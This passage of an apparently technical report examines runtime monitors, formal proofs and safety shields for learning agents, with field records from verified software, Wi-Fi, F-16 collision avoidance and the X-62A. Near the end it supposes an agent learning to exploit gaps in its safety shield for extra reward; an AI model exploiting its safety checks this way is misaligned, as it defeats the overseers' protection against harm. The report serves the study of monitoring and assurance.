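Checking only successive pairs of readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose the model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and a sensor accurate to within 0.1 measures that speed as 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Each successive pair is consistent with a constant speed, but the first reading implies a speed of at most 0.60 and the fourth at least 0.64, so no constant speed fits all four. Mitsch and Platzer also construct a monitor that carries the range of possible values forward, which would raise an alarm at the fourth reading. The theorems for both monitors assume that the sensor never exceeds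 its stated error.

The wider a model's bounds, the fewer observations count as violations. A gauge stuck at 60 litres never contradicts the 2017 abstraction, but the ModelPlex tank model predicts the exact change in volume, so a stuck gauge soon causes an alarm unless the chosen flow is zero.

### Betting against the model

A single transition rarely contradicts a probabilistic model. If the model gives a gust of wind a 5% chance, only a pattern over many steps can show that the model is wrong. But repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step would eventually produce a false alarm even if the model were right.

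Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, avoid this by treating the monitor as an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, the gambler stakes everything on a bet that assigns a payoff e(x) to each possible outcome x. The bet is fair if

Σ_x p(x) · e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p that the model permits

The payoff for the actual outcome multiplies the wealth, and the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α. The probability that a correct model ever causes a false alarm is then at most α, however long the run lasts. The proof has four steps:

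1. If the model is correct, every bet is fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1.
2. This remains true if the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α and keeps it from then on.
3. With this stopping rule, every run that has caused an alarm by step n has a wealth of at least 1/α at step n. If the probability of such a run is q, the expected wealth is at least q/α. It is also at most 1, so q is at most α.
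4. The same limit holds for every n, and therefore for the whole run.

This result, known as Ville's inequality, applies to one run at a time. An operator who monitors 1,000 robots with α = 1% can expect up to ten of them to cause a false alarm, even if every model is correct.

### The windy corridor

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that moves left or right along a corridor. In the model, a move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55.

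For a move to the right, the gambler can choose a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. The highest expected payoff that the model allows is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. Under the real wind, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per move, which means that the wealth typically grows by about 4.5%. It reaches 20, the threshold for α = 5%, after about 67 moves to the right, and 100, the threshold for α = 1%, after about 103.

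The average logarithm matters because the payoffs multiply. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff under the real wind is higher, but the first slip permanently reduces the gambler's wealth to zero.

The delay can also depend on when the wind starts. Suppose moves to the right succeed 75% of the time at first, as the model allows, and the gambler places the 1.1 and 0.4 bet on each of them. After 100 such moves, the wealth has typically fallen to less than a millionth. If the wind then starts, the alarm at α = 1% takes about 455 further moves instead of 103. Kurečka and colleagues note that one can also use the same bets to build a detector for departures that begin partway through a run.

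### What can happen before the alarm

Suppose the corridor ends in a staircase on the right, and a robot ten cells away from it keeps trying to move left. In the model's worst case, the robot slips to the right 35% of the time, and the probability that it ever reaches the stairs is (0.35/0.65)¹⁰, or 0.2%. A shield with a threshold of 1% would permit these attempts to move left. With the real wind, the robot slips 45% of the time, and the probability is (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or 13.4%.

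Even a gambler who knew the true probabilities would need about 217 moves to the left, on average, to reach a wealth of 100. When the robot slips unusually often, evidence accumulates faster, but the robot also reaches the stairs sooner. If it gets there within 58 moves, the wealth can't have reached 100 beforehand. The probability of getting there that soon is 5.9%, almost 30 times the 0.2% that the model allows for the whole run. The monitor can't prevent these falls even when it works as designed.

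Raising α shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Keeping the robot further from the stairs is usually more effective, because it leaves room for the mistakes the robot makes before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. To choose that distance, the designer has to assume how strong an unexpected wind could be, just as the prediction monitor needs a bound on the deviation.

### Choosing what to bet on

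In practice, the wind is unknown, so a monitor has to learn which bets are profitable. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitor designs in a corridor of 13 cells, with α = 5% and an agent that chose left 90% of the time.

| Monitor | What its bets depend on | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reference | The true probabilities | about 130 |
| Coordinate-based | The predicted probabilities and the cell positions | about 350 |
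| Score-based | The predicted probabilities only | about 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | Separate estimates for each cell and action | about 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor is slow because it detects the same wind separately in every cell. The coordinate-based monitor can combine evidence from all cells, which works well here because the wind is the same everywhere. Its advantage would be smaller for a local disturbance, such as a draught at a single door.

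The proposed monitor places many different bets in parallel and averages their wealth, so the most successful bets soon dominate the average. The evaluation covered 925 monitoring instances in 23 environments, which were 18 Markov chains (MDPs without choices of action) and five grid worlds, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps per instance. In the 148 instances where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5%.

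Of the 210,221 runs in which the ideal reference raised an alarm, the new monitor without coordinates missed 5.0%, a score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and a transition-wise monitor missed 21.5%. In the grid worlds, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the new monitor detected the mismatch.

These percentages exclude the runs in which even the ideal reference raised no alarm within 10,000 steps. Those runs made up about a tenth of the 233,100 runs with a wrong model, which came from 777 instances. As in most of the earlier simulations, the researchers also chose the mismatches themselves, for example by swapping probabilities or adding wind.

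### Scores and their blind spot

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well the model predicts instead of testing whether it is correct. The monitor scores each prediction against what happens next. At each step, it reports a range for the average expected score, and with a chosen probability, every range reported during the run contains the true value.

One of their scores is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. If the model predicts success with probability 0.75, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for a success and 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 for a slip. Lower scores are better. A correct model would average 0.375.

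The agent's moves in the windy corridor succeed 95% of the time in one direction and 55% in the other. If it moves left and right equally often, its success rate averages exactly 75%. The average score is then 0.375, the same as if the model were correct, so no amount of data will reveal the wind through this average. Kurečka and colleagues show that bets based only on such scores fail here for the same reason, although a monitor that distinguishes the two directions can detect the wind.

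A score is also hard to interpret alone, since even a perfect model of a fair coin predicts each toss badly. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare two models on the same observations. For each of eight benchmark systems, they made a wrong model by replacing each probability with its inverse and rescaling the results. Their monitor identified the true model as better after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they only added moderate noise, it reached a decision after 71 to 105 observations in five systems and reached none within 1,000 in the other three. Operators of a real system don't have the true model, so they would need to use a trusted older model or a simple guess as the reference.

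An average can also hide a rare but important error. One unexpected transition in 1,000 changes the average Brier score by at most 0.002, even if that transition leads into a state that the model treats as unreachable. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted version that lets the designer emphasize transitions that matter for safety and ignore mismatches that are irrelevant to the rule. But the designer has to know in advance which transitions matter.

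### After the alarm

The simplest response is to stop, if stopping is safe. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

A *fallback controller* can carry out a more complicated manoeuvre. ModelPlex takes the fallback from the verified model, which is a problem if the alarm has shown that the model is wrong. If a train's monitor detects that the brakes are weaker than assumed, emergency braking is still the best option, but the calculated stopping distance is too short. A good fallback relies on fewer assumptions than the main controller, or at least on different ones.

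In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed a way for a learning agent to return to states that its model describes. The agent chooses only verified actions as long as its observations fit the model. When they don't, it stops prioritizing efficiency and tries to learn a way back. The original proof doesn't cover the actions it takes on the way, so this response makes most sense when the fallback has no proof either.

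*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method for switching among verified models. Designers write several models in advance and prove a controller safe for each. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every model that the observations haven't yet contradicted. For example, one model of a train might assume that the brakes slow it by 0.9 m/s², and another by 0.7 m/s². From 30 m/s, the train needs 500 metres to stop in the first model and 643 metres in the second. The agent has to allow 643 metres until a gentle test of the brakes rules out the second model.

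This guarantee requires one of the models to be correct. If the brakes slow the train at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 900 metres to stop, and neither model allows for that. The operator would at least learn from the test that both models are wrong and no proof applies. The specification repair tested on the mine pump and the adaptive bounds for the train also update the model during operation, but neither requires a complete list of models in advance.

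An alarm doesn't always mean danger. In the corridor, the gambler who bets on moves to the right would raise the same alarm if the staircase were on the left, even though the wind would then make a fall less likely. Stopping the robot would only delay it. If this happens often, operators may ignore alarms or switch the monitor off. Mitsch and Platzer suggest revising the model when violations are frequent.

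### What no model monitor can catch

A model monitor can't detect a wrong specification. If the level-crossing barriers close on a trapped car, every barrier and train may still be moving exactly as modelled, in which case the monitor won't raise an alarm.

Some departures from the model don't affect the observations, so a monitor can't detect them. If a surge adds half a litre a second to the tank while a leak removes the same amount, the level changes as predicted and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the leak is flooding the basement. The monitor also misses a sensor that fails but still gives plausible readings, unless a second sensor gives conflicting ones.

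Finally, the *first departure from the model may already make an accident unavoidable*. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, 41.8 metres apart. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car has 86.8 metres in which to stop, even if a monitor detects the harder braking instantly. With a response time of half a second and braking at only 6 m/s², the rear car needs 90 metres, so it hits the front car at about 22 km/h.

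## Field records of verified and runtime-assured systems

Engineers have relied for years on proofs and runtime overrides in deployed server software, wireless networks and aircraft. Few of these systems include a learning agent, but they depend on the same kinds of assumptions as shields, and their records show which of these assumptions fail in practice.

### Bugs around verified software

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocol that keeps the copies consistent is the hardest part to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs of their protocols. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of code review and testing.

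| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that programs were correct when the prover had in fact crashed. |

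Such connecting code typically has only a few hundred lines, but nine of the 11 bugs found in it made servers crash or hang. Some of the bugs broke an assumption of the proof. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer value.

One of the 11 bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory. Its logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory limits. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this bug to the runtime environment, so the number of protocol bugs remains zero.

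IronFleet's specification doesn't require protection against duplicate requests. When researchers switched off this protection by changing seven lines of code, the program still passed verification. The original server had the protection, so the gap hadn't harmed anyone. The developers didn't consider the gap a bug because their definition of the guarantee never included the protection, but a bank using the software might if a customer's transfer went through twice.

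For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. The total bug counts aren't comparable, because the unverified systems were mature products with many more features and users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that the useful comparison is with software checked by other methods at the same cost.

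The verified systems were research prototypes and the bugs came from an audit, so the study can't show how often a deployed server would fail, but it does show where to test. The study's toolkit focuses on the specification, the tools and the connecting code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In a shielded system, the labelling function and the link to the actuators would deserve the same testing.

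### A secure handshake with a missing property

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This four-way handshake confirms that both sides know the shared secret and gives them a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret, as Vanhoef (2017) recounts in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. There was also a separate security proof for the encryption protocol, and apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in over a decade. Vanhoef then found one that works as follows:

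1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, and sends the fourth message. It numbers its encrypted packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
4. New packets now use combinations of key and number that the phone has already used.

The encryption combines each packet P with a stream of bits S that depends only on the key k and the packet number n:

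C = P ⊕ S(k, n)

Here C is the encrypted packet, and ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If two packets share the same k and n, the streams cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who can guess one packet can therefore calculate the other without learning the key. The secrecy theorem remains true throughout the attack.

The missing property was that a device installs each key at most once:

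G(install → X G ¬install)

The encryption proof assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key, but the handshake proof didn't guarantee this, so the system failed even though both theorems were correct. A shield has the same problem if its proof assumes accurate labels but the proof about the vision system establishes something slightly different.

The decade without reported problems was weaker evidence than it seemed, because ordinary radio interference can also destroy the fourth message and cause a second key installation, but the connection keeps working and users have nothing to report. In 2018, Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed their own first countermeasures. Later formal models that include key installation reproduce the attack when the countermeasures are absent, and have been used to prove that the improved countermeasures work.

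### Pulling a jet out of a dive

The F-16 fighter has one of the best-known records of a runtime override. Its pilots sometimes lose consciousness during hard turns or become disoriented in cloud. If a crash is imminent, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes it as a runtime assurance system in which the pilot is the unverified controller. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classes it as a Simplex design because it switches completely to a backup.

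The software repeatedly predicts the path of a pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. At constant speed and with the wings level, the height lost in the pull-up is

Δh = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, n the pull in multiples of g, and g the acceleration due to gravity. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 450 metres at 5 g. If it can manage only 4 g, it loses about 590 metres. Each second of delay before the pull-up costs another 177 metres.

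The system therefore needs a margin above the terrain. The FAA VAIL project, an online guide to this kind of software, lists four sources of error the margin should cover: the aircraft's measured state, the predicted recovery path, the terrain data, and timing. Together, these errors make up the system's disturbance model.

A large margin would cover larger errors but trigger more pull-ups that pilots consider unnecessary. According to Hobbs and Li, the designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so the system waits until after a pilot would normally react. A worst-case shield instead puts the safety rule first. The designers had a practical reason for their ranking, since pilots may turn off a system that annoys them, and a pilot in one study said a single mistake would probably be enough.

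The evidence before deployment was 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command. If the pull-ups had been a random sample of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below 0.18% at 95% confidence. But the testers chose the dives, and pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather.

The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2014. The system had saved four pilots by mid-2016 and 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one early case it recovered a jet whose pilot had lost consciousness during training.

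The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, states in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. The FAA VAIL project reports a rate of zero for such deaths since the system was installed. Even if no equipped F-16 has crashed this way, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would show only that the success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence, so the 98% figure has to rest on other evidence, such as reconstructions of past crashes.

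Counting saves also requires judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which uses a simpler version of the software with a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered the jet, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the alarm.

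The tests also exposed a problem with letting the pilot override the system at any time, as the designers initially did. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, testers found that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the jet below the minimum altitude. The fallback depended on having sole control of the aircraft, much as shield guarantees depend on the "no bypass" assumption.

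### A proved filter in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter with a formal safety proof on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. Instead of switching abruptly, their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Here h is the smallest safety margin the jet would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began now, and β sets how quickly the filter's influence fades as the margin grows. At h = 0, λ is 1 and only the backup command remains. By the theorem, a modelled jet that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whatever the pilot does.

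In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights, with limits on altitude, position and load. Pilots tried to break the limits. The jet stayed within its altitude and position limits, but the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g.

The overshoot came from a false modelling assumption. The model describes the load N as

N′ = (u − N)/τ

where u is the commanded load and τ is the response time. With this equation, the load approaches the command without overshooting, so limiting the command is enough. The real control system is more complicated. The commands stayed within the limit, as they did for the remotely operated robot that came slightly too close to a switch, but the machine did not follow them exactly.

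Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and suggest a safety margin or a better actuator model to remove the overshoot. Their model also treats the jet as a single point and leaves out wind. These simplifications caused no altitude violations, perhaps because the filter began to intervene well before the jet reached the altitude floor. Intervening early reduced the usable airspace but left room for model errors.

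### Checking collision advice against a proof

Airliners carry software that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed the existing system, TCAS. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that its designers computed from a Markov decision process. The table is too big to prove correct entry by entry.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which relative positions and speeds are safe for each type of advice, then compared these safe regions with the ACAS X table. "Safe" means that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

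The proof assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more. For strengthened advice, it assumes a response within three seconds at a third of g or more. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the sensors are perfect.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If it stays level for five seconds and then responds as assumed, it is 100 feet higher after about 10.6 seconds. If the pilot takes eight seconds to react, the aircraft has climbed only 26 feet at that same point. The actual proof is more conservative because it also covers the case where the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

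The comparison confirmed parts of the ACAS X table as safe and produced counterexamples in others, which the researchers passed on to the development team. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) refined the test in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* to accept advice that is safe only if the system corrects it later. They still found conflicts between the theorem and the real advice. A conflict might not lead to a collision, because the other aircraft might turn away. The results are design problems found during development, before the system entered service, so they don't measure how many collisions ACAS X has prevented.

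TCAS has prevented several collisions, but its record also shows why the assumption about pilots matters. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with it collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A theorem that assumes the pilot follows TCAS's advice does not cover cases where the pilot follows the controller instead.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre badly, perhaps out of confusion. The proofs still need a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft.

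### A statistical record on the road

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has much better records of how much its driverless taxis have operated. Its own analyses have found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. This is statistical evidence about the whole system, and it depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison. There is no public proof that a runtime component keeps the cars within a formal safety rule.

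A low crash rate doesn't rule out faults in rare situations, and Waymo has recalled its software several times. If a driverless car enters a freeway construction closure and tries to get around police cars holding back traffic, but doesn't hit anything, the crash statistics stay the same. Even a few collisions there would hardly change an average over all miles, because closures are rare.

A shield wouldn't automatically keep a car out of a closed lane, because a car can obey a following-distance rule perfectly and still drive into one. The designers would need a rule about closures, and a labelling function that recognizes a closure from cones, signs or a parked patrol car.

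### Successes that nobody counts

Published cases probably overstate how often verified systems fail, because researchers are more likely to write about a flaw in a proved protocol than about another year without problems. Suppose 1,000 systems have proofs and 2% of them contain a serious flaw. If researchers write about 90% of the flawed systems and 1% of the others, about 18 of the 28 published cases describe a failure. A reader who took them as a fair sample would put the failure rate at about 65%.

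Publicity can also favour success, because an air force has more reason to announce that software saved a pilot than to announce an unnecessary pull-up. The F-16 count doesn't include the number of dangerous dives, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Flight hours alone wouldn't be enough, because a fleet with more disoriented pilots would have more saves with the same software.

Wi-Fi is used very widely, but breaches are hard to detect because a successful eavesdropper may leave no trace. Waymo counts both miles and injury crashes, so its record is more informative about crash rates than any record from a verified system, even though Waymo has no formal proof of safety.

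### Learned agents behind safety limits

No published field record appears to report operating hours, interventions and violations for a shielded reinforcement-learning agent in routine service. The hardware tests of learned filters on robots and cars were short trials.

The closest case is again the X-62A, which learned agents began flying in late 2022. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which monitors over 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the agent, stabilizes the jet and hands control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in practice in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the learned agents.

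This arrangement made rapid changes possible. AFRL reports that the team could update the agents from flight data and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems. More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed during the programme, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it.

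The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) mentions some differences between the early flights and the simulations, but no major problems. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how often the automatic trips intervened. If they never did, the flights are evidence about the agents but provide little evidence about the protection.

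The safety trips also differ from a shield with a proof. The filter of Singletary and colleagues has a proof, but only human pilots flew with it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a related filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62A, where the filter prevented violations after the researchers had tuned its parameters. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test of such a combination. Every scenario would be prepared in advance, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over.

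The assumptions would be much harder to meet in real air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A flies without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

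## How much a proof adds to the total evidence of safety

No shielded learning agent has a long public operating record, so anyone who has to approve one must weigh a proof about a model against a limited number of tests. The two are hard to compare because they cover different things. The theorem for a worst-case shield has the form

for every policy π and every environment E in M: no run of π with the shield breaks the rule

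where M is the set of environments that the abstraction allows. A statistical certificate has the form

for policy π₀ under conditions D: P(a run breaks the rule) ≤ p, at confidence 1 − δ

The theorem doesn't apply outside M. The certificate doesn't apply to any other policy, or to π₀ under other conditions.

### What each claim covers

| | Worst-case shield proof | Test of a penalty-trained policy |
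|---|---|---|
| Agent still learning | Covered | Not covered |
| Agent retrained | Still covered | Needs a new test |
| Brakes replaced | Model needs a new check | Needs a new test |
| Rare event in the model | Covered like any other | Easily missed |
| Hazard nobody modelled | Not covered | Covered as far as it occurs in the test |
| One accident | Some assumption was false | Compatible with the certificate |

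The difference is greatest during exploration, when an agent has to try actions to learn their consequences. A penalty-trained agent learns partly from its own violations, which are harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that penalties don't guarantee that the agent avoids unsafe actions even after exploration. Testing can't certify the agent while it explores because its policy keeps changing, whereas a shield covers it from the first step.

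Updates raise a similar problem. Suppose a company retrains a delivery robot every week and wants to show each time, at 95% confidence, that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. This takes 2,995 failure-free runs per version, or about 156,000 a year. The shield's proof carries over to each version without new runs, but other changes can invalidate it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. For a shield, material changes include fitting new brakes and retraining a neural network that supplies the labels.

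Tests easily miss rare events. An event that happens in 1 of every 10,000 runs has only a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 2,995 runs. The proof covers that event fully if the abstraction includes it. But tests on the real system are better at finding hazards that nobody thought of. If some houses have a second inlet pipe to the water tank, a random sample may include one of those houses, even though the model omits the second pipe.

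After an accident, a proof helps investigators find the cause. If the system broke the rule and the proof is correct, at least one assumption was false. If someone was hurt although the system kept the rule, the specification was inadequate. With a probabilistic shield or a certificate of at most 1 failure in 1,000 runs, however, a single accident may be one of the failures that the guarantee allows. Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely state their assumptions in a precise and testable form, which may make the cause harder to find in practice.

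### Adding up the doubt

Let p be the proved risk, and let q be the probability that some assumption fails, including the assumption that the rule covers every relevant harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q

With a proved risk p of one in a million and a 1% chance q that the model is wrong, the bound is 1.0001%. A better proof that lowered p to one in a billion would barely change the bound, while lowering q to 0.5% would nearly halve it.

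The bound is pessimistic because a false assumption doesn't always cause harm. If r is the probability of harm when an assumption fails, the bound becomes p + qr. If r is 10%, the bound is about 0.1%. The proof gives no information about r, so engineers have to estimate it in other ways, such as with the simulations that deliberately assumed the wrong tyre grip.

The risk to a fleet also depends on what the 1% refers to. If an assumption fails independently in 1% of runs, it will fail about ten times in 1,000 runs on average. If the 1% is instead the chance that a model shared by the whole fleet is wrong, there is a 99% chance that no run is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average risk is the same, but an operator might find the second case much harder to accept.

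For errors that can occur at any step, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that the proof covers for n steps should keep the rule with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this is 96.5% for a one-hour run, so a model that is almost always right at each step can still leave a 3.5% risk per hour.

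A test of 2,995 runs without a failure bounds the risk at 0.1%, a tenth of the 1.0001% above. Checking the shield's assumptions to the same standard takes about as many observations, so the proof saves few observations at first. It saves more after retraining, because measurements such as the tank's inflow remain valid.

Showing that q is extremely low by observation alone is as impractical as showing that a failure rate is extremely low. Engineers can sometimes use well-understood physics instead. For example, the diameter of a pipe and the maximum pressure in the mains limit how fast water can enter a tank, which is more convincing evidence than gauge readings from any number of ordinary days.

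### A complex channel beside a simple one

An agent that rarely misbehaves and a shield that is probably correct can be much safer together than either alone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to calculate the benefit. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

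Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems can greatly underestimate how often both fail, because the same demands tend to be difficult for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the product is 1 in a million. But even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 10,000.

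Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by describing the simple channel B with a different number. Instead of its failure rate, they use the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. For the complex channel A, p_A is the ordinary probability of failure on a random demand. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B always shuts the reactor down when necessary.
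2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. The probability of a system failure is then at most P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B.
4. Perfection is a fixed property of B and doesn't vary between demands. Learning that B is imperfect therefore "tells us nothing" about whether A will fail on this one, and P(A fails | B is imperfect) is just p_A.

The result is

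P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

Assessors don't know these probabilities exactly, and a single misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes:

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming no common cause. With C at 1 in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total above 1 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) return to the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may depend on each other.

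Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a complex system with a simple monitor, an arrangement similar to a shielded agent. If a penalty-trained agent would break the rule in 1 in 1,000 missions on its own, and its shield has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is again 1 in 100,000 missions, plus a term for anything the agent and shield share. Penalty training is therefore a useful complement to a shield because it reduces the risk 1,000-fold if the shield has an error.

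"Perfect" is a stronger claim than "proved correct", because the specification in the proof may be wrong. A sensor or a labelling function also can't be called perfect, because it may work well on some demands and badly on others. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the agent and the shield may both fail, just as two ordinary channels can fail on the same hard demand. Shared sensors therefore belong in the extra term, which may be the largest part of the risk for a robot that relies on one camera.

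The product covers only dangers that the monitor misses, but unnecessary interventions can be dangerous too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor worked as specified when it treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays. The plane was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the readings were correct.

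### When the agent trains against its shield

The independence in step 4 is plausible for a nuclear protection system because the primary system doesn't adapt to flaws in the secondary one, whereas a learning agent may adapt to flaws in its shield. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shield has a gap, and that using the gap earns extra reward. If the agent trains with the shield switched on, it may learn to use the gap in, say, half its missions. P(A fails | B is imperfect) is then 50% instead of 0.1%, and the risk is 0.5%, which is 500 times the 0.001% calculated by assuming independence. This is a realistic concern because optimising agents do find gaps in fixed rules.

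Training with a shield can weaken the bound even if the agent never finds a gap, because a shielded agent may not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. If it proposes at least one unsafe action in every mission, p_A is 1, and the bound is no better than the 1% chance that the shield is imperfect.

Developers could instead train the agent to be safe on its own and add the shield afterwards. This makes independence more plausible but may reduce performance, as it did in the simulated attack-and-defence game. They could also train with one shield and add a second, separately built monitor that the agent never encounters in training. With either method, testers should measure p_A on the finished agent and count actual harm. If they count only violations of the shield's own rule, the test will miss any harm that the rule doesn't cover, just as the shield does.

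### Extending guarantees to general AI

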